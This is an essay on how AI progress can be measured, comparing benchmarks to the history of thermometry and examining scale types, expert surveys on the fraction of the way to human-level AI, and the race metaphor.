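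Kuhn thought that in physical science the theory usually came first, and scientists accepted it long before they could measure well enough to test it. His example was Dalton's law that elements combine in whole-number proportions. Some of the best measurements at first contradicted the law, and chemists improved their methods by assuming it was right. Temperature may therefore be an unusual case. It is also a success, unlike the quantities that people tried to measure and then gave up on. Chang's account shows that useful measurement can come before a good definition, but not how often it does.

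### Operationalism

The American physicist Percy Bridgman created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before. Every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to invent new ones with nothing to check them against. He took a much quicker way out of the circle, writing in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", a view called operationalism. If temperature means only what a certain thermometer reads, there is no law left to test, and choosing a way to measure something is the same as defining it.

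Boring expressed the same idea in psychology four years before Bridgman's book, when he remarked that intelligence is what the tests test. He later supported operationalism in psychology and seems to have coined the name "operationism" for it, according to Chang's *Operationalism* (2009) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

The standard objection to operationalism is that two procedures could never measure the same thing. Bridgman accepted that measuring length with a ruler and measuring it by timing light involve, strictly speaking, two different concepts. By the same reasoning, mercury thermometers made with different glass measure different quantities, so a 5°C gap between them isn't an error and Regnault's test has no point. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that science would end up with endless concepts of length and temperature, when one of its aims is a simple, unified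 account of the world. Operationalism also makes every measure automatically valid, including intelligence tests.

Bridgman replied that people could keep one name for two procedures if the results agreed wherever both could be used. But he considered this only a practical convenience, and wanted evidence before concluding that the two procedures measured the same thing. He later admitted that his sentence equating concepts with operations went too far when taken out of context.

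I think Bridgman's theory of meaning was wrong, but he was right to be cautious. People use the word "reasoning" both for what logic puzzles test and for what contest mathematics tests, and it is sensible to treat these as two abilities until results show that they correlate. Some later psychologists kept this caution without the theory of meaning, treating their operational definitions as working definitions.

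### Which step AI has reached

AI has an approximate counterpart for most of the steps in this history:

| Thermometry | Nearest counterpart in AI | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Felt heat | Impressions from using a model | Good for large differences, disputed for "intelligence" |
| Thermoscopes | Benchmarks | They rank models fairly well |
| Fixed points | Human baselines | They depend on which people took the test |
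| Numbered scales | Capability indexes, time horizons | In use, but with very different trends |
| Regnault's test | Equivalent versions of one benchmark | Possible now, but scores often change |
| Kelvin's definition | A theory of ability | Missing |

The post *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem* describes benchmarks much as Chang describes thermoscopes. Their scores can loosely rank models and show when a model can do something new, but they don't reliably show that one improvement was bigger than another.

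Human baselines are the natural candidates for fixed points. But *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), which cites Chang on temperature, points out that even the large international school tests PISA and TIMSS underrepresent how much education varies around the world. A "human-level" score may therefore depend as much on which people took the test as on the AI. Human baselines are roughly where boiling water was in 1776, when people had yet to agree on the conditions that would keep the boiling point fixed.

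Researchers have built numbered scales for AI capability anyway. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a 2026 post, compares two of them. The research group Epoch AI publishes a capability index, which gives each AI system a single score estimated from its results on many benchmarks. METR publishes each system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. The index has risen in nearly a straight line, while time horizons have grown exponentially. By comparison, the alcohol and mercury thermometers in Chang's table never differ by more than 6 degrees.

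AI measurement is roughly where thermometry was in Halley's time. Existing tests rank AI systems well and produce numerical scores, but nobody has established the fixed points that would make scores from different tests comparable.

Regnault's test needs no theory, so AI researchers can use it now. They could write several versions of a benchmark that differ only in ways that shouldn't matter, such as question wording, and check whether each model gets the same score on all of them. The results so far aren't encouraging. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that AI evaluations need a theory of capability, notes that AI systems are highly sensitive to small changes in their input, even when the changes aren't designed to confuse them.

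But it isn't clear what to conclude when the scores differ. Regnault could blame his thermometers, because he assumed the bath had only one temperature. A model may not have only one level of ability at a task. If it solves a problem in one wording but not another, the benchmark may be faulty, or the ability may be fragile.

### How far the comparison holds

AI developers can train their models to do well on benchmarks, which has no equivalent in measuring temperature. The people who write benchmarks also choose tasks that tell current models apart. Two measures may therefore agree only because the same models shaped both, which weakens the evidence that epistemic iteration depends on.

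The capability index and time horizons may already provide an example. Both appear to speed up in 2024, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests this could have happened without any acceleration in ability. Around that time, developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and testers began using more tasks that separate such models sharply. The agreement between the two measures may therefore not be independent confirmation that progress accelerated. By the post's own account, the evidence for this explanation is far from conclusive.

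Temperature also turned out to be a single quantity, because objects left in contact, including the thermometer, end up at the same temperature. One number per object is enough to predict which way heat will flow between any two of them. Ability doesn't behave this way, since one model may be better at Python programming and another at translating Latin. The METR employee makes this point and adds that it isn't clear what to measure, because a model's performance can depend on the software around it.

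Researchers have estimated how many separate abilities AI models have by checking which benchmark scores rise and fall together. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, these studies reach different numbers, and an Epoch AI analysis in 2025 found two. The blog attributes the differences to narrow sets of benchmarks and to changes in which models people test. It also says it is inconsistent to claim both that models have only one to three underlying abilities and that their performance is "jagged", meaning excellent on some tasks and poor on others. That seems too strong to me, because one common ability could explain most of the differences between models even if some models did much better or worse than expected on particular tasks.

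The comparison with temperature can still hold if capability is several things, because felt heat was several things too. In the eighteenth century Joseph Black noticed, with the help of thermometers, that melting ice absorbs heat without getting any warmer, so the amount of heat in something and its temperature must be different quantities. Benchmarks might similarly help researchers split "capability" into parts that they can measure separately, though they would then have no single scale for how far AI has come.

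The problem would be more serious if people disagreed about ability because they value different things. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* contrasts temperature, whose meaning people can standardise, with quality of life, whose meaning they can't. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt similarly think poverty is too many-sided for one metric and needs different measures for different purposes. If general intelligence is this kind of concept, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues believe, repeatedly improving the measurements won't produce agreement on a single scale.

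AI also lacks a theory to do what thermodynamics did for temperature. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI measurement as nascent, without the formal foundations found in physics and psychology. Scaling laws could be a starting point. They relate a model's computing power, data and size to how well it predicts text. These relationships are quite regular, but so far they cover only prediction error, and nobody has a law that converts it into ability.

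Thermometers were useful for well over a century before Kelvin, so people can manage without a theory for a long time. But without one, mistakes are harder to locate. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) says that when benchmark results conflict with researchers' expectations, the benchmark, the expectations, or both may be wrong. The paper recommends suspecting the benchmark first, because the methods for checking benchmarks are still immature, and warns that revising the theory also changes the meaning of the term for what is being measured.

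Thermometer makers also had the advantage that water didn't change while they were studying it. Regnault could repeat an experiment from De Luc's time and expect the same result. An AI researcher who wants to correct a measurement from three years ago may find that the company that made the model has withdrawn it.

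## Distance covered and distance remaining

A benchmark that only ranks AI systems, as a thermoscope ranked hot and cold things, can show that this year's model beats last year's, but not that AI is halfway to human level. People often make both claims from the same chart. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that many AI papers open by calling progress fast. Few people say exactly how fast, which would require a better scale than a ranking.

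### The four quantities

Let $A$ be the level of AI at some starting date, $B$ the level now and $C$ the level at the endpoint, all on the same scale. Let $t$ be the time since the start. Then:

$$\text{distance covered} = B - A \qquad \text{rate} = \frac{B - A}{t} \qquad \text{distance remaining} = C - B$$

The fourth quantity, lag, is the time by which one developer or system trails another. It equals the time since the leader first reached the follower's current level. If the follower scores 70 now and the leader first scored 70 nine months ago, the lag is nine months.

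The time by which a follower lags the leader can shrink while the gap between their scores grows, so whether the follower is catching up depends on which measure is used. Suppose the leader took the past year to go from 50 to 55, and the follower is now at 50. The follower is a year behind and 5 points short. Over the next six months, the follower reaches 55 and the leader reaches 85. The follower is then only six months behind, but 30 points short.

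A lag between two developers also doesn't measure how far either is from AGI. They could be three months apart when work toward AGI has just begun or when it is nearly finished.

### Ordinal and interval scales

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to find out whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its 19 members argued for seven years, using a scale of loudness as their test case, without reaching agreement. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, who had helped develop that scale, replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that the real dispute was over the word "measurement". He proposed sorting scales by what people can do to the numbers without losing information.

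An ordinal scale shows only order. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 for the softest to 10 for the hardest, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, equal gaps between those numbers don't represent equal differences in hardness. You could relabel the minerals 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the scale would give the same information.

On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, though the zero is arbitrary. Celsius is the usual example. Something at 60°C isn't twice as hot as something at 30°C, but going from 30 to 40 is the same change in temperature as going from 60 to 70. You can move the zero and change the unit, as you do when converting to Fahrenheit, but nothing more:

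$$x' = ax + b, \qquad a > 0$$

Stevens also described ratio scales, such as length, which have a true zero. Claims about progress rarely need a true zero, because they compare differences between levels.

By his test, a scale that still serves its purpose after someone squares or cubes every value isn't even an interval scale. Squaring leaderboard scores of 90%, 80% and 60% gives 81%, 64% and 36%. A buyer who wants the best model still makes the same choice, so the buyer needs only an ordinal scale. A journalist who wants to know which model improved most since last year needs an interval scale, because squaring can change the answer. If one model rose from 40% to 60% and another from 80% to 95%, the first gained more, by 20 points to 15. After squaring, the second gained more, by about 26 points to 20.

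This objection also applies to percentages when they are used to measure ability. A score of 80% means twice as many correct answers as 40%, but not necessarily twice the ability. If the last twenty questions on a 100-question test are much harder than the first twenty, a model that goes from 80% to 100% has probably improved more than one that goes from 0% to 20%.

People who test search engines have the same problem. Two of their best-known scores, Average Precision and Discounted Cumulative Gain, aren't interval scales, according to *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), but experimental papers in the field average them anyway. *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022) explains that the things on an interval scale must be equally spaced in the real world, so that equally spaced numbers can describe them. For AI, someone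 would have to find three models such that the second is better than the first by exactly as much as the third is better than the second, and there is no agreed way to do this.

The odds of success might serve as an equal unit. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a dispute among test designers about this. Some think it is meaningful to say that one student's odds of answering a class of questions correctly are twice another's. Others reply that the ability scores used to calculate those odds are merely convenient, because any change that preserves their order gives an equally valid model.

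Stevens saw little point in outlawing the averaging of ordinal scores, because psychologists did it all the time and often learned something from it. But he warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal, which is a serious problem if you want to know how big the steps are.

Common claims about AI progress need quite different things:

| Claim | What it needs |
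|---|---|
| "Model B beats model A" | Order |
| "This lab is nine months behind" | Order and dates |
| "Progress is twice as fast as before" | An interval scale and dates |
| "AI is half way to human level" | An interval scale and an endpoint |
| "AI will reach human level in 2040" | An endpoint, and the speed over the ground ahead |

Kuhn's observer only had to say which of two theories came later, so the first row was enough. But even an ordering must meet certain conditions. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* gives transitivity as an example: if model X is at least as capable as Y, and Y is at least as capable as Z, then X must be at least as capable as Z. Where two standards conflict, Sen's rule leaves some pairs unordered.

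The third row also covers claims that progress is speeding up, because they compare the sizes of two gains. Suppose the best scores in three successive years are 20, 40 and 60. Progress is steady, at 20 points a year. If we square the scores, the gains are 1,200 and 2,000, so progress is speeding up. If we take logarithms instead, the gains are 0.30 and 0.18, so it is slowing down.

### Half way, a third of the way, two-thirds of the way

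Now add an endpoint. AI scored 20 ten years ago, it scores 60 today, and human level is 100. The share of the distance covered is

$$f = \frac{B - A}{C - A} = \frac{60 - 20}{100 - 20} = 50\%$$

This fraction survives a change of zero or unit. If every score $x$ becomes $ax + b$, then

$$\frac{(aB + b) - (aA + b)}{(aC + b) - (aA + b)} = \frac{a(B - A)}{a(C - A)} = \frac{B - A}{C - A}$$

Water that has warmed from 20°C to 60°C is halfway to boiling. In Fahrenheit, it has warmed from 68 to 140 on the way to 212, which is 72 of the 144 degrees, so it is still halfway.

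The fraction doesn't survive bending the scale. The last column assumes that AI covers the rest at the same average speed as the first part:

| Scale | Start | Now | End | Share covered | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 20 | 60 | 100 | 50% | 10 |
| Squares | 400 | 3,600 | 10,000 | 33% | 20 |
| Logarithms | 1.30 | 1.78 | 2.00 | 68% | Under 5 |

All three rows keep the scores in the same order, so if the scores are only ordinal, the rows describe the same facts equally well. Raising the scores to the tenth power also preserves their order, but it puts the distance AI has covered at 0.6%. Other curves could give any figure above 0% and below 100%. On an ordinal scale, then, "half way" means only that AI has improved and has not reached the goal.

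That is the worst case. *On Measurement Scales Neither Ordinal nor Interval* argues that some scales fall between ordinal and interval, and AI scores may well be among them. If researchers had good reason to think that the true scale curves no more than the square in one direction and no more than the logarithm in the other, they could say that AI is between 33% and 68% of the way. That range is wide, but it would rule out claims that AI has barely started or is nearly there.

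The fraction also depends on $C$, which people change more often than they acknowledge. When a benchmark saturates, testers usually replace it with a harder one. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* points out that the old human baseline isn't much use on the new test. Testers have to measure people again, along with the old AI systems if they still exist. Otherwise a chart may show AI falling from 95% of human level to 40% in a month even though no system got worse.

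To get from the fraction to a date, someone has to assume a future speed. The simplest assumption is that it equals the past average, which gives

$$\text{years left} = \frac{t}{f} - t$$

The choice of scale doesn't change the date a system passes a human expert, but it can change the forecast, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on another. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, forecasters who had extrapolated time horizons said they didn't know what time horizon would mark the AI whose arrival they were trying to predict, or whether any finite one would. They also reported strong disagreement about how sharply the trend would bend upward, enough to produce vastly different predictions.

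### Hanson's informal survey

Some people have asked experts directly what fraction of the distance has been covered, without using a scale. The economist Robin Hanson, an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, presented a paper at a 2012 conference on probability in AI after about twenty years away from the field. The best demonstration he saw there was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges found 26.7% of its sentences true and 7.9% of them relevant to the main event, which impressed Hanson because he knew how hard the problem was.

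In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed, based on talks he heard at a conference, that the field had come 5 to 10% of the way from where it stood twenty years earlier to human-level abilities, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. He then asked experts he met at workshops and private events the same question, and added their answers to the post until 2017, when he had about 15.

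AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* collects the answers. (AI Impacts is a group that studies forecasts about AI.) The last column here applies the formula above to some of them:

| Expert | Field | Year asked | Covered in 20 years | Years left at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | 180 |
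| Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | 2013 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Henry Kautz | Language | 2016 | 10% | 180 |
| Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | 2017 | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

Hanson wrote that if 5 to 10% was typical, there was probably at least a century to go at current rates, "and maybe a great many centuries". This is looser than the 180 to 380 years that the arithmetic gives. He called the calculation an outside view, meaning that it projects the past record forward without any theory of what human-level AI would require.

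He also had a rule, which he spelled out in 2013, that experts should judge a field as people conceived it twenty years earlier. Otherwise, they could draw its boundaries around whatever happened to work. Asking in 2013 about "statistical machine translation" rather than translation, for example, would mean choosing a method already known to have worked. The rule fixes $A$ and $C$ before the results are known, which is good practice for any measurement of progress. However, it may not count progress in directions nobody had thought of at the start.

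The method is extremely sensitive when the estimated fraction is small. The difference between "5%" and "10%" is easy to overlook in conversation, but it changes the implied date by 200 years. Cardie's and Kautz's answers, given three years apart about much the same field, imply human-level language ability around 2093 and 2196 respectively. Kautz's date is later even though he had noticed acceleration over the previous five years.

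Some of the answers didn't fit the question. Boi Faltings said that programs for constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in timetabling) were already above human level twenty years earlier and had since moved further ahead, and Kautz agreed. When $A$ is already above $C$, the formula gives a negative fraction for an improvement. For example, a start of 120, a present level of 150 and an endpoint of 100 give −150%. Timothy Meese estimated 5% for research on early vision in humans, where it isn't clear what "human level" would mean.

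Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the AI textbook with the chess forecast, gave Hanson examples instead of a fraction. He said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, that deeper question answering had far to go, and that search engines had far surpassed people at finding relevant pages. AI Impacts found this hard to fit into its table, but Norvig's answer is easier to defend than most of the percentages because it requires only putting levels of performance in order and setting a few thresholds.

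### The 2016 survey

In 2016 AI Impacts put a version of Hanson's question to a larger group of machine learning researchers. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), each respondent first named the research area they had worked in longest, and for how many years. The survey then asked them to consider three levels:

- A: the state of the area when they joined it
- B: its state at the time of the survey
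- C: the state at which software would have "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area"

They had to give the fraction of the distance between A and C that the area had covered so far. They then had to say whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their time in the area, or about the same in both.

This differs from Hanson's question in two ways. It covers however long the person has worked in the area, which may be three years or thirty, and it omits his rule. Many respondents gave "deep learning" as their area. That name became popular because the methods worked, so it is the kind of boundary Hanson was worried about.

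AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* turns both sets of answers into dates. (HLAI is human-level AI.) For each person, it divides the number of years by the fraction, subtracts the years already past, and then subtracts the time between the survey and 2020. It assumes that progress continues at the average rate so far, and that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. The medians are:

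| Whose answers | Years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 36 | 2056 |
| 20 or more years in the field | 142 | 2162 |
| 10 or more years in the field | 86 | 2106 |
| Under 10 years in the field | 24 | 2044 |

A single answer of 5% in 2012 produces exactly the first figure. Dividing 20 by 0.05 gives 400 years, and subtracting the 20 years already past and the 8 years from 2012 to 2020 leaves 372.

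### Why the answers differ so much

Experience explains part of the spread. Hanson asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. Filtering the 2016 answers the same way, as he suggested, raised the median from 36 years to 142. Only eight people had that much experience, so a couple of different answers could have changed this figure a lot. But the 38 people with ten years or more also gave a longer estimate than the newcomers.

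AI Impacts suggests two reasons why veterans might imply later dates. Most of the progress may be recent, so someone who averages over twenty years includes a long slow stretch that newcomers never saw. Or newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen. The first explanation has some support, since 67% of those in the 2016 calculation thought progress in their area was accelerating. (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper about the survey, gives 65%, with 11% reporting a slowdown.) Among Hanson's experts, only four of the nine who answered reported acceleration.

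But acceleration may not be enough to explain the difference between these estimates. To get 142 years, someone with twenty years in a field has to answer about 12%. To get 24 years, someone with five years has to answer about 15%. The veteran's twenty years include the newcomer's five. If the two work in the same field and agree about where it is now and where human level lies, the veteran's fraction must be at least as large as the newcomer's, not smaller, even if all of the progress came in the last five years.

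These are only illustrations, because the medians don't show what any one person answered, and veterans may work in different fields from newcomers. A newcomer with three years' experience would need to answer only about 10% to be consistent with the veteran's 12%, if about four-fifths of the progress came in those three years. Still, judging by these numbers, some people seem to give a fraction that sounds about right, whatever the period. If so, the method mostly measures how long each person has been in the field.

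The two surveys also covered different fields. Hanson's included analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, where the estimates were low, and no one in the 2016 survey named either. Both samples could mislead. AI Impacts notes that machine learning researchers may leave out subfields that matter for human-level AI, that some important subfields may not exist yet, and that people might recognise a system as AGI when only a few subfields have reached human level.

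AI Impacts also left out every answer of 100% or more from the 2016 data, because it wanted to know how much was left in the unfinished subfields. This fits awkwardly with its assumption about the median subfield, since a finished subfield surely counts towards the median. Leaving such answers out makes human-level AI look further away. The effect here is small because AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 responses, and dropping four from the bottom of a list moves the median up by only two places. If the survey were repeated today, the same rule could remove far more answers. If 90% of subfields were finished, for example, the estimate would come entirely from the slowest 10%.

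Another result suggests caution about the whole exercise. People who named all of machine learning as their area gave a median of 32 years, while those who named a narrow subfield gave 44. The first figure should be larger, because if machine learning as a whole reaches human level, its parts presumably have too. The published group sizes, 69 and 70, also add up to more than the 107 responses, so at least one of them is wrong.

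The overall figure of 36 years matches a direct forecast. When AI Impacts asked for the year with a 50% chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median answer was also 2056. The match is less reassuring because respondents gave different answers when the question was worded differently. Those who first considered particular jobs and then all occupations gave a median of 90 years from 2016, compared with 40 for the direct question. Those asked for a probability by a fixed date gave the original milestone a 30% chance within 40 years, when it should have been 50% to match the direct question.

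The effect of wording persisted in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Their combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of machines beating people at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance of full automation of every occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two endpoints ought to be close together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes this gap of about 69 years to framing. Grace and colleagues thought so too, but couldn't rule out that respondents understood the questions differently, for instance by counting physical work in one and not the other. Either way, forecasts that differ this much between two descriptions of $C$ can't give a very precise value for $(B-A)/(C-A)$.

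### Straight lines and growing inputs

Even a correct fraction can give a badly wrong date. Savings that start at $1 and double every year reach $32 after five years, which is 3% of the way to a goal of $1,024. The formula gives a remaining wait of 160 years, but the savings will reach the goal in only five more, because five of the ten doublings needed have already happened.

AI might resemble the savings, since its inputs have grown exponentially. Computing power for AI research rose roughly a thousandfold in the two decades before Hanson's first post. If "current rates of progress" means that this growth continues, computing power would grow by a factor of about $10^{56}$ in 372 years, which is far beyond what physics allows. It is hard to believe that human-level AI needs that much, since evolution produced human brains with vastly less.

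This is a strong objection to the 372-year estimate, but it doesn't show that the true figure is small. Computing power may not be what limits progress. If it is, its growth has to slow down eventually, which would slow later progress too. The objection shows only that drawing a straight line from 5% relies on a contestable assumption, that each later step towards human level will take as long as the first ones did, even with far greater resources.

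### The estimates against 2026

Enough time has passed to check some of the forecasts. At Cardie's rate of 20% in twenty years, natural language processing would be 33% of the way to human level by 2026. At Kautz's rate, it would be 15% of the way. The same models now translate, summarise and answer graduate-level science questions, and they do the deeper kind of question answering that Norvig thought had far to go. They still make mistakes that a careful reader wouldn't, but few people would say they have come only a third of the way from the systems of 1993 to a human reader, let alone 15%.

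Robotics has progressed less, though faster than Dollar's answer implied. At a rate of under 1% in twenty years, robotic grasping would have gained less than another 0.6% between 2014 and 2026. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes a November 2026 test by the robotics company XDOF in which OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6.2 Astra controlled a two-armed robot. The model attempted each of 16 tasks thirty times and succeeded on average 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for its predecessor two months earlier. It tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 valid attempts. According to the report, robot models usually do well at simple grasping and placing, and much worse with tools and soft objects.

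The 41% figure is a success rate on 16 chosen tasks, not a measure of how far robots have come toward human level. A person might score 100% or 95% on the same tasks. The claim that performance doubled also depends on the scale. The success rate slightly more than doubled, the odds of success nearly tripled, and the failure rate fell by about a quarter. The test does show that the newer model is better and can do two things that none of the others could. Nobody has a score for the robots of 1994 on these tasks, so there is no newer figure to replace Dollar's percentage.

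Mathematics provides a clearer check, because the experts gave dates. In 2023, the experts surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave AI an even chance of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals by about 2045. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* describes how AI proved dozens of theorems within a few weeks in the middle of 2026. Its author had predicted in January that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Within months she decided she had been wrong, though on a closer look the case was less clear-cut than she had assumed. The 2045 estimate now looks far too late, even though the survey's task is somewhat harder, since the full 2016 wording requires AI to routinely come up with such theorems itself and prove them.

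Shorter-term forecasts have erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with what happened over the previous 18 months and found that the public, experienced forecasters and AI experts had all underestimated progress. The main exception was leaders of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic.

The fractions are harder to mark right or wrong. If language is most of the way there in 2026, Cardie's 2013 figure of 20% may have been correct and progress then became much faster, or the field may already have been at 50% without anyone being able to tell. Both explanations fit every benchmark score from those years, because the same progress can be accelerating on one scale and steady on another. Choosing between them would have required an interval scale in 2013, and there still isn't an agreed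 one.

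## Where the picture of a race fails

"Half way to human level" makes sense only if AI development is enough like a race. When Hornigold compared the two, he admitted that nobody knows the route or the distance, but AI development lacks other features of a race too. A sprint has one track, a fixed finish and a common unit of distance. Anyone can survey the track beforehand, and the runners don't change it by running. AI has no common unit, since most of its scores are ordinal. The comparison might still hold without one, because people held races long before they had metres.

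### One track

Runners differ in only one way that matters, which is how far along the track they are. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, compare AI systems in nine ways. One is performance, $\psi$. The other eight are resources that somebody has to pay for: data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, human effort, computation, network facilities and time. A user who knows what each is worth can turn them all into one number:

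$$U = B(\psi) - \sum_x C_x(r_x)$$

Here $B$ is the benefit of the performance and $C_x$ is the cost of using an amount $r_x$ of resource $x$. But users have different costs. A large technology company may pay for far more computing to get a modest speed-up, while a student with a laptop would not. Each can rank every system, but their rankings will differ. Without a shared $U$, we have only Sen's rule, which leaves many pairs of systems unordered. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues use the term "Pareto front" for the systems that no other system beats outright.

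The paper applies this to DeepMind's Go programs, using three of the nine dimensions: playing strength, computation, and how much the program learned from human players. AlphaGo Lee, which played the champion Lee Sedol, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, are both on the front. AlphaGo Zero is stronger and needed no human help, so AlphaGo Lee can only be there because it used less computation. AlphaZero isn't on the front, although people consider it a breakthrough. The paper's explanation is that AlphaZero also plays chess and shogi, and the three dimensions leave out generality.

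Adding generality as a dimension would put AlphaZero on the front without removing the systems already there. Barring ties, any new dimension can add systems to the front but cannot remove them.

A pair from October 2026 shows how the choice works in practice. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests into an "Intelligence Index". Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on it at a cost of $10.04 per task, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27. If a buyer would pay $v$ dollars per task for each extra point, Opus is the better choice when

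$$3v > 10.04 - 1.27, \quad \text{so} \quad v > 2.92$$

A law firm that values a point at $5 would be right to say that Opus is ahead, and a student who values it at ten cents would be right to say that Sol is.

Two models can also be impossible to rank on ability alone. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch AI's capability index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A new model can also do better than its predecessor on one index and worse on another. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol gained 2 points over its predecessor on the general index and lost 3 on the coding index, mainly because its answers on one test more often left out key facts.

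Most of these abilities improve together over the years, so a single track is a tolerable approximation for comparing models built three years apart. The approximation is worst for competing models released within weeks of each other, which are the ones people most often describe as racing.

### The right track

A system might improve on every measure people use, even if its approach doesn't lead to general intelligence. In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel named the "first-step fallacy", which is to treat an early success as the first step towards the final goal. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up the term and complained that AI researchers imagined a continuum with AI at the end of it, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making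 progress towards landing on the moon. Melanie Mitchell, one of the experts Hanson asked, repeats both remarks in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021).

The monkey twenty metres up a tree is closer to the moon, by about one part in 19 million of the distance. Better climbing and taller trees will never cover the rest, because getting to the moon takes a rocket, and people build rockets on the ground. So a measurement of distance covered can be accurate and still give no reason to think that the method will keep working.

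Mitchell gives three examples of systems that people announced as first steps: the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Five years later, we can see that GPT-3 was an early step, since OpenAI's current models come from the same line of language models. Deep Blue won by searching through enormous numbers of moves, a method that contributed little to today's general models.

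Her oldest example is also weaker evidence for her case than it seems. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple neural network, to walk, talk, see and write. This was absurd as a forecast for the next few years, but the perceptron was a precursor of today's neural networks, which do talk and write. DeepMind's Go programs also built on one another. AlphaGo Zero learned without the human games used to train AlphaGo, and AlphaZero extended a similar method to other board games.

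In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), Dreyfus later described the fallacy as predicting ultimate success from limited early success. He is right that this is a mistake, but that doesn't show that the early steps lead nowhere. Better evidence of ultimate success would be that a method carries over to new tasks without much redesign. Deep Blue's search did poorly by this test and language models have done very well, although they could still run into an obstacle that nobody has noticed.

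People can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss an approach that later succeeds. Neural networks were a neglected area until around 2010, so anyone who measured AI by its best scores in the 1990s would have given them little credit. A race gives no credit to a technique slightly behind the leading one, but Martínez-Plumed and colleagues would count it as progress if it is very different, since it might take over when the leading one stalls.

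### A finish that moves

When a machine does something that people thought required intelligence, critics often decide that the task didn't require it after all, as McCorduck complained. Steve Newman defends these critics in *The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 post on his blog Second Thoughts. He argues that with some problems, you can't see the whole task until you have solved part of it. One of his examples is chess, which he treats much as Chollet does. Another is GPT-4, which did well on a school biology exam that seemed to demand real reasoning. Newman concluded that shallow reasoning plus vast knowledge was enough to do well on it.

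He compares this to cancer research. Researchers found drugs that killed cancer cells, but a drug that worked for one patient failed for another, and they learned that cancer is many diseases. As they made great progress, they also discovered how much more there was to do.

Newman's argument justifies moving the finish line in some cases, but critics can abuse it. Moving the line is a correction if they can say what was wrong with the old test other than that a machine passed it. They could with chess, because the winning programs couldn't do much else. Critics should also say what would satisfy them next before they see how the systems do, and keep admitting that the old task is solved. If they reject each test a machine passes and never name a new one, they are evading the evidence.

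Refusing to move the finish line can also be an evasion. By 2021, programs had beaten the human baseline on several tests with names like "reading comprehension", so anyone who kept to the agreed finish line would have declared reading solved. One headline announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But Mitchell explains that programs could exploit statistical patterns in the questions on many of these tests without having the skill the test was named for.

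Companies that run benchmarks move the finish for a more practical reason. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its index because models had saturated it. The index now includes a set of physics problems, CritPt v2, from which the testers removed 30 of the 70 questions because seven leading models had solved them on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra gets 72% of the remaining 40. If it would also get the easy 30 right, its score on the full set would be

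$$\frac{0.72 \times 40 + 30}{70} = 84\%$$

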